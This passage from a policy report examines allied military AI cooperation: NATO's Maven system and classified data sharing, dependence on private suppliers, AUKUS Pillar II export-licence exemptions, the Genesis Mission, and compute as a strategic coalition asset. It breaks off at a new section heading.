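Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO has cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. The software accepts any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. The milestone is more about the software than the people using it. In March Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills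 of understanding what it can do for us".

NATO bought Maven for its own headquarters, and each member decides separately what to give its national forces. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen Palantir's products, while Germany and France have not adopted Maven. A German brigade under NATO command could therefore appear in Maven at NATO headquarters even though its own staff do not have the system.

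### The warfighting cloud

NATO's leaders announced their "transatlantic warfighting cloud" in one sentence at Ankara, without a design, a budget or a date. So far it consists of several separate projects.

The day before the leaders' declaration, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's computer systems, hired the consulting firm Accenture for a cloud called the Protected Business Network. NATO called it a foundation for classified work and linked it to a new "transatlantic cloud architecture". But the network carries data only up to Restricted, the lowest classification level. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reports that NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said at an Amazon conference that about 80 percent of administrative and operational work happens at that level. In its annual report for 2025, NCIA expected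 the network to be fully in place by 2029.

More sensitive material needs separate systems. NCIA is merging several of NATO's Secret networks into one that will serve 32 sites, and expects to accept the finished system at the end of 2027.

NATO also wants a secret cloud for data from the war in Ukraine. Assistant Secretary General Tom Goffus said in late 2025 that the cloud could start work in January 2026 and that the data would go to a joint training centre in Poland, according to Tiền Phong's *NATO xây dựng 'đám mây tuyệt mật' để hợp nhất dữ liệu*. In the longer term, he wanted members to supply the sensors and NATO to fuse the data they collect. The centre is also due to get a Google cloud with no connection to the internet, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cloud sovrano e AI*.

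The general-purpose cloud is thus furthest along at the level of secrecy that matters least in battle.

### Rules on secrecy

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's military transformation, thinks the main obstacle is no longer technical. On 25 November 2026 he told journalists in Brussels that the allies already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*.

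Goffus had also said that NATO had enough equipment for the Ukrainian data but lacked the security policy to run it safely. Major General Paul Lynch, the alliance's deputy intelligence chief, said in May 2026 that members were sharing even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. Private companies sell this data, so it should be easier to share than a government's own secrets. Military Times reported that Lynch wanted new classification guides and release rules, which he called "unglamorous work".

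NATO's older rules protect networks. Everyone on a Secret network is cleared for what is on it, so connecting it to a less secret network is risky, even to pass on something harmless. Under the newer approach, each piece of data carries a label stating its sensitivity and permitted uses, and the system checks every user against the label. NATO has prepared standards for these labels. Its policy still keeps Secret data out of commercial clouds, and Browne expects a gradual move to a mix of commercial and in-house systems.

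NATO gives up some AI capability by keeping data in-house. Browne said NATO runs smaller AI models on its own machines for intelligence and logistics, while public clouds offer newer models and more compute.

Allies can save time by relying on one another's security assessments. In September 2026 Amazon Web Services became the first giant cloud company to win approval for NATO Restricted data. Spain carried out the assessment, and NATO published the result to all members, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*. Other members still have their own approval processes but can start from Spain's assessment.

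Vandier also proposes using AI to help decide what to release. Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre* reports him as saying that an ally does not always have to share its whole "library", because AI could pick out the useful information, mask some of it and send only what the other side needs. In the drone example, the filter might pass on the drone's position and speed but hide the microphone's location. AI would be faster than human review, since no officer could check thousands of echoes one by one.

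The idea has some serious problems. A filter has to read everything before it can decide what to hide, so it would probably have to run on the owner's network, under the owner's control. The owner cannot take back a secret that the filter releases by mistake. But a filter that releases too little repeats the fault of Link 16, because a program that removes whatever looks unimportant will remove faint echoes. A filter also needs a policy to apply, so someone in Vilnius has to decide what Lithuania does not want Finland to see.

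Software can at least check that systems follow the policy. Browne described agents that do this continuously, an approach he calls "policy through code". It is unclear whether governments would trust such checks. NATO's cyberspace commander, Major General Rainer Beeck, called trust a major challenge at a conference in Izmir in November 2026, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*. Vandier told the same conference that the allies needed trust in the architecture, the data sharing, the AI agents and the decision tools.

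### How far AI strains the alliance

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg anticipated Vandier's complaint in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that AI would make it harder for allies to operate together because some would lack the technology and others would face political barriers to sharing the data it needs. He also argued that AI would make joint decisions harder because leaders would have less time to consult and might not trust a system that cannot explain its conclusions.

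NATO's experience strongly supports his view on data. Six years after he wrote, officials still describe getting classified information released as their main obstacle.

Vandier says AI lets different weapons systems communicate, which makes common technical standards less critical, though not obsolete. He calls this extraordinary news for NATO. The radar test in Romania offers some support for his claim.

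Lin-Greenberg's worry about members without AI has only partly come true. Maven gives officers from small countries the same tools as American officers when they serve in the same NATO headquarters, and shared clouds could spare small members the cost of large data centres. The clearest division over Maven is about dependence on Palantir, which France and Germany want to avoid, and has little to do with wealth or skill. Both countries could afford the system.

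Lin-Greenberg seems to be right about decision time. Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, says that some targeting work that took days or weeks now takes minutes, according to Gândul's *Comandantul Armatei SUA în Europa laudă Armata Română pentru o performanță*. He has also said that algorithms could generate thousands of options for attacking targets. Russia's jet-powered drones can fly at more than 400 kilometres per hour, so one detected 60 kilometres from a border could cross it within nine minutes. Governments cannot hold a proper consultation in that time, so they would need to have agreed the rules beforehand. Grosswald identifies the lack of such rules as a gap.

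Advance agreement would fit Lin-Greenberg's recommendation that allies write procedures and standards before they need them, but it would not remove his concern about trust. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said on 23 November 2026 that humans must keep control of decisions made with AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. But a commander with a few minutes and a thousand options will probably see only the handful that the software ranks highest. If allied governments then disagree about whether to fire, some may also doubt the ranking.

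### Private suppliers

Companies own much of the infrastructure that connects sensors to commanders. In November 2026, NATO acknowledged that its communications, troop movements and supplies increasingly rely on civilian networks and services that armed forces do not control, according to *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Ukraine had discovered the risk a few weeks earlier. Many of its drones depend on Starshield, the military version of Starlink satellite internet, which the American company SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 13 and 14 October, Ukrainian forces noticed that connections failed when equipment moved faster than about 160 kilometres per hour. By 24 October, the service was working again at more than 400 kilometres per hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed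 Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

Drone units say the speed cap returned on 10 November over Russian-occupied areas. The cap makes drones easier to shoot down and leaves interceptors little chance of catching jet-powered attackers, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. In The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Ukrainian military sources said on 27 November that the cap was still causing very high drone losses on some missions and had forced commanders to cancel others.

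It is unclear who imposed the cap. Mint reports that SpaceX chief Elon Musk ordered the October limits. Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield, and President Trump says he did not order the restriction, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*. Ukraine has had to negotiate with the Pentagon, SpaceX and the administration at the same time. Ukraine is not a NATO member, and Washington might hesitate longer before limiting an ally's service, but an ally would have no better technical means of overriding a cap.

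Palantir says nothing similar could happen with Maven. Its executive vice-president for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, told Reuters that customers have full operational control and that neither the company nor the US government can shut the software down remotely. He added that it can run without Palantir's staff, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Exame notes that this is the company's own assurance, not an independent technical finding. The claim is plausible because software on NATO's own network does not need a satellite controlled by someone else. However, Maven would still need updates and could become obsolete if the supplier stopped providing them.

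Some allies object to the supplier's access as well as its power to withdraw. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Mosley replies that the customer decides whether Palantir's staff take part, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned.

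Vandier prefers to rely on competition for protection, but he said in May that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir, according to ERR's *NATO tippjuht*. He wants companies to build systems that work together, so that members can change suppliers. Lynch, by contrast, wants NATO and its commercial partners to use one common AI model and interface. A single model would make it easier to compare intelligence from different members, but it would also leave them all dependent on one supplier and exposed to the same errors. Running several models, as Maven can, looks safer, even if analysts then have to explain why two models disagree.

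### American standards and federated data

Members can change suppliers only if the products follow a common standard, and whoever controls that standard gains another kind of power. ECFR gives the example of the Government Reference Architecture, new American software that lets drones from different manufacturers run on a common base and accept new algorithms. The US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see the source code of substantial parts, although the software is nominally open source. Some elements also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports, which could restrict foreign sales of European drones built around them.

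ITAR has already limited what Ukraine could do with European weapons. Britain and France supplied it with Storm Shadow cruise missiles (called SCALP in France), but Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data came under ITAR, so their use required Washington's approval.

ECFR wants every participating government to be able to read the source code of NATO's common systems. An independent multinational authority would certify and distribute the software, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of the Linux operating system, which many companies adapt for their own products. If the United States refused, the European Union would build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, which would be expensive.

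Supporters of the current approach reply that members can join a common network without giving anything up, because in a federated design each state controls the data it collects and sets the terms on which others can access it. Norrie says the eastern-flank network will work this way. The Atlantic Council argues that federation suits an alliance of sovereign states, because members can share processing and fusion without handing over ownership. It also wants NATO to require common standards for all new surveillance equipment by 2029. Captain Bennett Hellman, an American engineer on the eastern-flank project, described its design as "a common open-source architecture that anybody can plug into".

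Federation does a lot to address the fear of losing control of data, but much less to reduce dependence on software. Lithuania could keep every radar recording on its own servers and still lose the link to Finland if the Americans stopped maintaining the network. The two countries would then have only their recordings and the older connections.

A separate European architecture would end that dependence but would bring back the original problem of connecting two networks, with American forces on one and many of their allies on the other. ECFR's multinational authority would avoid this, and is the better option if Washington can accept it. The United States would have to give up exclusive control of software it developed, but in return its forces would get data from more allies.

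NATO could meanwhile measure how dependent it is. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, its assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said in November 2026 that the alliance should practise continuity "realistically" and be able to withstand disruption to its AI tools. Commanders would learn more from an exercise in which Maven stopped receiving updates, or a commercial cloud failed halfway through, than from a supplier's promise.

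## Developing military AI jointly: AUKUS and technology licences

NATO bought Maven as a finished product, but Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are trying to develop some of their military AI together through AUKUS, a partnership they formed in 2021. Of its two parts, Pillar I is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI.

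### What joint development adds

Governments that build an AI system together have to show each other what goes into it, which a government selling one can keep secret. Suppose the three AUKUS navies want a model that recognises submarines by their sound. Each navy has recordings from its own patrols, and a model trained on all three collections should recognise more kinds of submarine in more sea conditions than one trained on a single collection. But the recordings are very secret because they reveal which submarines a navy has followed.

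The partners also need places to test the model. Software that works in deep water off Scotland may fail in the warm shallows north of Australia. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, points out that current tests validate deep-learning systems only for the conditions tested, which makes a foreign test range valuable. At the time the United States had bilateral test agreements with eleven countries, including Australia and Britain, and a joint programme with the other Five Eyes members. Under these agreements a country can use another's range and pay for each test. Stanley-Lockman thinks purpose-built joint test sites might be better technically, but they require partners to coordinate and commit money together, most of which paying per test avoids.

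Rights over a jointly trained model are harder to settle than rights over older weapons. Partners who develop a jet engine can each own the parts they designed, but a model's weights are shaped by all the partners' data, and a navy that leaves the project can't reliably have the effect of its recordings removed. The partners therefore have to agree beforehand who may run, retrain and sell the model, and whether a departing member keeps its copy.

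Engineers need permission to explain their work to foreign colleagues. ITAR, the American arms export rules, covers technical data and expert help as well as hardware, so a conversation about how to retrain a model can require a licence.

### The AI trials

Pillar II started with working groups on undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic weapons, and electronic warfare, and two more on innovation and information sharing.

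Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran the first AUKUS AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a single swarm to find and track military vehicles. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying. In wartime, such retraining could let a swarm recognise a new type of vehicle without returning to base. The British government called these achievements world firsts, but its announcement gave no accuracy figures.

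A trial in South Australia later that year tested British and American robotic vehicles in more hostile conditions. The organisers attacked the vehicles with jamming, lasers and interference with their navigation, to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

The work on maritime patrol aircraft is closer to everyday military use. All three countries fly the P-8A, which hunts submarines by dropping floating microphones called sonobuoys. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced common AI algorithms that process data from each country's sonobuoys, for use on the P-8A and other systems. An algorithm that works on one country's aircraft should need little adaptation for the other two. The ministers did not say how many more submarines the algorithms found or how many false alarms they raised. The public evidence from all this work shows that the three countries can exchange and run one another's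 models, but includes little about how well those models perform.

### Pillar II in late 2026

Pillar II got its first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, almost five years after the partnership began. According to the Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, the partners will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. The vehicles are to guard seabed cables and pipelines, gather intelligence, hunt submarines and carry out strikes.

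The early deliveries may involve little joint design. According to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*, each country will start by developing its own payloads, and jointly designed ones will follow. Even so, the British navy should be able to fit American and Australian payloads to its vehicles, which would improve interoperability.

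The publicly announced funding for the software side of AUKUS is tiny compared with the spending on submarines. Four companies will share £3 million in a competition on the command and teaming of undersea systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. Australia's initial payment for its new submarine yard is A$3.9 billion.

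The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (3 December 2026) credits Pillar II with useful arrangements for cooperation and experiments. Its author, Bryce Barros, warns that a successful experiment does not by itself deliver anything to sailors. He wants the partners to start from a military problem they share, and to check whether existing equipment or different tactics would solve it before they experiment. He would judge Pillar II by how well its products meet agreed requirements and how long they take to reach users. This is a sensible test, but the partners have not published the figures needed to apply it to the 2023 trials.

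### Licensing a piece of AI software

Pillar II's clearest achievement so far is a change in American export law. An American company might want to send an Australian firm the code for software that lets drones fly as a swarm, help that firm adapt it, and let the Australians pass the new version to a British firm.

Before September 2024, the company would normally have asked the State Department to license the export of the code and approve a technical assistance agreement covering its engineers' help. The Australian firm would have needed American permission to pass the software on, unless the original approval allowed this. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 already exempted some trade within approved groups of Australian and British users, but they might not have covered everything AUKUS planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions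 and AUKUS Cooperation*.

The State Department (2024) then created an exemption from ITAR, and finalised it with changes in December 2025. The company no longer needs a licence if the transfer meets these conditions:

- It takes place within Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
- Everyone involved is a national government body, a registered American company or an "Authorized User", meaning an Australian or British organisation that the governments have vetted.
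- The software is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which Congress must be notified, and the deal does not involve making major military equipment abroad.
- The paperwork carries the standard warning about where the goods may go.

More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Britain introduced a matching licence for its exporters. The US Commerce Department, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses, also dropped many of its requirements for the two countries, according to Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026).

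The excluded list in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* of the Code of Federal Regulations does not mention AI. Whether AI software qualifies depends on the military system it belongs to.

| System | Can it use the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Flight controls for drone swarms | Yes; the list spares them from its exclusion of missile technology |
| Radar that recognises types of target | Usually, unless another entry applies |
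| Sonar that detects and classifies submarines in real time | No, if it meets one of three technical criteria, such as operating below 20 kHz |
| Classified software for intercepting and analysing signals | No |
| A defence product that fits no existing category | No, unless the State Department specifically allows it |

The swarm software therefore passes if it meets the other conditions. The submarine-recognition model probably does not, and the P-8A algorithms may have the same problem, although a separate exemption covers transfers made by or for the US government. The last row matters for AI in particular. A new kind of military system could fall into the catch-all category and be excluded because nobody anticipated it when writing the list.

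The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list would exclude about 18 percent of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, within its usual target of 60. A wait of that length matters more for a model that engineers retrain every week than for a submarine hull, unless the licence also covers later versions of the model.

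The exemption also lets the United States keep some control over what its partners build. If an Australian firm uses American technical data to make a defence product, it needs American authorisation to send it to Japan. The department also considered a case in which Australia hires an American company to advise on a classified intelligence system, using only information that Australia supplies. The company can't use the exemption if its advice is classified, because the department wants to control American expertise as well as American data.

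Companies have been slow to use the AUKUS licence exemptions. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters urging them to use exemptions instead of applying for licences by default, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The letters did not change the law. Companies' caution is understandable, because a company that relies on an exemption has to judge for itself whether its product qualifies, while one that applies for a licence gets an official decision.

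In May the three defence ministers promised to shorten the excluded list. A separate rule in September removed some underwater vehicles from ITAR, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). Vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds generally stay under ITAR only if they are designed with navigation abilities beyond following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. The rule therefore made simple vehicles easier to export but kept controls on the autonomy that Pillar II is supposed to develop. The State Department says it will also review its rules on autonomous capabilities.

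### The Genesis Mission

An export exemption lets partners exchange software but does not give them the compute to train it. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It will link the supercomputers, data and robotic laboratories of the 17 American national laboratories, according to The Strategist's *Genesis, the National AI Plan*. The Department of Energy runs the programme, so it is outside the remit of the defence ministries that manage AUKUS.

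In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All 24 were American, according to *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026). The order sets out in detail how companies can take part, through cooperative research and development agreements. These are established contracts between federal laboratories and outside partners, with terms on security and on who owns the results. For international partners, the order has only a general sentence about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

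Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI governance researcher, wants Congress to make the Energy Department offer similar agreements to Australia and Britain. Under his plan:

- The governments would approve access in advance for agreed priorities, such as autonomous systems, and consider exploratory research case by case.
- Congress would receive notice of the largest allocations of computing time.
- Allied data would stay in secure compartments, with records of who had used it.
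- Australia would control any model trained on its classified submarine data, and technical safeguards would stop the United States from opening it alone.

Sofi argues that the allies' alternatives are poor. Britain plans a supercomputer of comparable scale by 2027, and Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon, due the same year, but neither is a shared facility for joint research. He probably overstates the need for one. A model that only classifies sonar recordings can be far smaller than a frontier model and may train well on a national machine. His case is stronger for large models that combine many kinds of sensor data.

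The security objections are serious, and Sofi raises several of them himself. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so both would have to vet the same researcher. Some researchers have family or educational ties to rival countries. Each additional user could also give a spy a way in, and some of the national laboratories design nuclear weapons. Australia would also worry that a future American government might interfere with the research or the data stored there.

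Separate compartments and audit records would reduce the risk of theft, but they would do less to settle who controls the models. Sofi says Canberra alone should decide who receives an Australian model, but he also says models trained through Genesis would remain under ITAR. If American staff or technical data contributed to a model, ITAR would normally require Washington's permission before the model went to a fourth country. For Canberra to decide alone, the agreement would need an explicit exception, and the State Department's record on the AUKUS exemption suggests that it would resist one.

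The Strategist suggests that Australia build a national computing zone in the Northern Territory, aligned with Genesis but not dependent on it. This would give Australia more control over its data but cost much more. A more modest arrangement would copy the test-range agreements. Australia and Britain would pay for individual training runs and offer the Americans time on Australian and British machines in return.

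### Three members

Pillar II can attempt all this because it is small. Its three members already share intelligence through Five Eyes, and vetting 700 organisations is easier than vetting the defence industries of 32 countries. Even so, the members struggle to agree on rules. Each keeps its own list of excluded technologies, and the State Department says the lists will never match perfectly because national laws differ.

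Pillar II, however, leaves out most of the allies' data, engineers and customers. Canada belongs to Five Eyes, but the law behind the AUKUS exemption does not include it. Canada does have older exemptions of its own. When companies asked for easier onward transfers to NATO and Five Eyes countries, the State Department refused.

It has since become more open to other partners. On 3 December 2026 a senior official said the department hoped to move soon on a "general license" that would approve some transfers in advance (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). The department did not name the eligible governments or equipment when it outlined the plan in November (IANS, *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners*). The announced plan covers "defence articles" sent to governments, so it would help an ally buy finished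 equipment but may do little for a Canadian company or a Japanese university that wants to build a model with American engineers.

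## Compute as a shared strategic asset

The AUKUS partners can now exchange much of their military software, but they have no shared supply of compute to train it on. Some researchers want to go much further and build a coalition of democracies around compute. The most detailed proposal is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in June.

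In 1951 six European states founded a community on coal and steel, partly to make another war between them impossible. For compute to serve a similar purpose, members must be able to deny it to outsiders, see who holds it and control its supply. It must also be scarce enough for a share to be worth having, and a share must keep its value long enough for a promise of one to matter. Compute meets most of these conditions fairly well, but its value doesn't last.

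### Compute, oil and enriched uranium

Compute can be withheld, because governments can apply export controls and cloud companies can close accounts. Oil is harder to withhold because oil from different producers is largely interchangeable. When Arab producers embargoed the United States in 1973, prices rose everywhere, but other countries' oil still reached American ports. Enriched uranium is easier to withhold because it moves in small quantities between licensed facilities.

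AI chips fall somewhere in between. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Exclusion also lasts only as long as suppliers want it to. The American think tank CFR estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

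Compute is also rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for the others. This currently applies to making chips as well as running them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes the allocation of chips as zero-sum, because older designs take up the same scarce production capacity as new ones. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved that capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered. Oil and uranium are also rival, but they are used up as fuel, while a chip is free again when a job ends. Allies can therefore take turns on one machine, though they can't save its idle hours for later.

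Large concentrations of compute are easy to find because their power supplies and cooling equipment show up in satellite images and permits. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used such evidence to map 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Oil tanks are about as visible, but enriched uranium is much easier to hide. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount would fit in a shoebox. However, a data centre's location doesn't reveal who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about cloud services, which let customers use many of the largest systems from abroad.

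The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of oil or enriched uranium. Dozens of countries pump oil and a handful of companies enrich uranium, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

Compute is harder to stockpile than oil or uranium. Oil can be stored in salt caverns for decades, and importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Chips stored in a warehouse would do no work and would fall behind the newer ones installed elsewhere. An alliance that wanted a compute reserve for emergencies would therefore have to keep its chips busy with ordinary work and agree beforehand whose computing jobs to stop in a crisis.

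### From minerals to data centres

Several countries contribute to an AI chip before it can be used. Refineries turn minerals into the pure materials that chip factories need. The factories print circuits on silicon wafers using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. These wafers yield logic dies, which do the calculations. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of memory dies stacked so that data reaches the logic quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory into one chip. The finished chip runs in a data centre, which needs a supply of electricity.

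| Step | Who holds it | How strong the hold is |
|---|---|---|
| Processing critical minerals | China | Dominant, though Australia, Canada and the United States have large reserves |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography |
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute |
| Advanced logic | Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
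| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Three main companies: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's process |
| Electrical equipment | Several states, with many critical parts from China | Large transformers take two to five years to reach North American buyers |
| Data centres | United States | About three-quarters of the performance of known AI clusters |

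Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips vary with the definition of "advanced". Insurance Journal (2026) puts it at 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips, presumably because it counts a wider range of chips than other estimates do. TSMC has begun making chips in Arizona and plans five more factories there, but a new factory takes two to four years to build.

The chokepoints that allies hold are constraining China. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Memory is the main bottleneck. Even if, in 2028, Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply it, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

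China also has leverage at the start of the supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that it could use its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries to delay production of robots and other devices that run AI. Rhodium also judges that only China has a credible path to self-sufficiency at every stage of the chain. The United States' lead in chips depends on suppliers in Asia and Europe.

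The best argument for basing an alliance on compute is that its members need each other to produce advanced chips. Nvidia's chips cannot be made without Dutch machines, but the Netherlands cannot make the chips on its own. An ally that abandoned the others would soon hurt itself. But members could also use their chokepoints against each other, so a dispute between two of them could stop production for all.

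An ally's bargaining power also changes as the scarcest input changes. CNAS found that electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production had overtaken it by 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what his company could make. Rhodium Group still describes energy and transmission as the core constraint outside China. Both may be right, since some companies have chips on order but lack power, while others have finished data centers but lack chips. An ally that offers cheap hydropower could therefore be essential one year and less important the next.

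### Who has the compute

The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Each country's share depends on whether one counts chips by location, shipping destination or owner.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China |
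| AI compute, by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | No comparable figure |

Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Still, the gap is very large. China's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

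Most American allies have very little AI compute. The European Union hosted less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major sites in operation.

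The balance of compute may not change much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, leaving roughly 69 percent for the United States. A pool containing every ally's compute would therefore be overwhelmingly American, with one very large member and many small ones. But it would be harder to free-ride on than deterrence because it would be a club good, which means members who didn't contribute could be excluded.

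### What attracts a data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues asked how other countries could attract a larger share. They built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt AI data centre and compared its value in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. A site of this size was at the frontier in mid-2024, but by March 2026 the largest sites had about ten times the capacity.

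The imaginary data centre belongs to a large cloud company that pays for it from its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The main assumptions are:

- Customers initially pay $10 an hour for each GB200, and the chips are in use 70 percent of the time.
- The price falls as newer chips arrive, and the owner replaces its chips every four years.
- The data centre takes a year to reach full capacity after it first opens.
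- Money that arrives later loses value at about 6 percent a year, after inflation.
- After twelve years the business is worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

They ran the model once for an owner that waits for a grid connection and once for an owner that uses on-site gas generators until the connection is ready, then averaged the results. The total value for the United States was about $10 billion.

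A year's delay is the most expensive local problem tested, costing the American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. A 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan costs $172 million if the buyer bears 60 percent of it. Land and labour matter much less, because computing equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost and its price is similar everywhere.

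The figure for delay is close to what the discount rate alone would produce. If an asset worth $10 billion arrives a year late, its value today is:

$10 billion / 1.06 = $9.43 billion

The loss is about $570 million. A higher discount rate would make delay look considerably worse. The model also omits the advantage a developer gains by training its next AI system sooner, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider critical. The estimate of $550 million per 100 megawatts is probably too low for frontier companies.

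### The country ranking

The UAE came first and the United States second, with a data centre in the UAE worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. Finland and Canada followed, and India was fifth. France, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were in the lower half, and Germany was last.

The ranking largely follows construction times. The estimated wait from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Small changes in these times would reorder the list. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise to second if its projects took a year less.

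The baseline also excludes the war with Iran. In a scenario where a long war delays Emirati projects by a year and raises construction and insurance costs, the UAE falls to sixth, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

The ranking is less reliable than the finding about delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their judgement to estimate timelines outside the United States from a limited number of projects, and they have only moderate-to-low confidence in those estimates. Their figure for connecting to the Indian grid relies mainly on two of one company's data centres.

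They also assume that compute earns the same revenue in every country. When they compared cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. In their model, 5 percent more revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data centre's value. By that ratio, a lasting 23 percent premium would add nearly 40 percent, more than enough to lift South Korea from the lower half to the top. They caution that the premium may not last and does not apply to training.

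The model treats power and permits as the source of delay. If chips are instead the scarcest input, faster permits in Germany would attract chips that might otherwise have gone to France or Canada, and the allies together would have no more compute than before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues could reply that they want a larger share of the world's compute in democracies, not a faster buildout overall, but allies that compete on speed are still partly competing with one another.

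### A coalition without a formal structure

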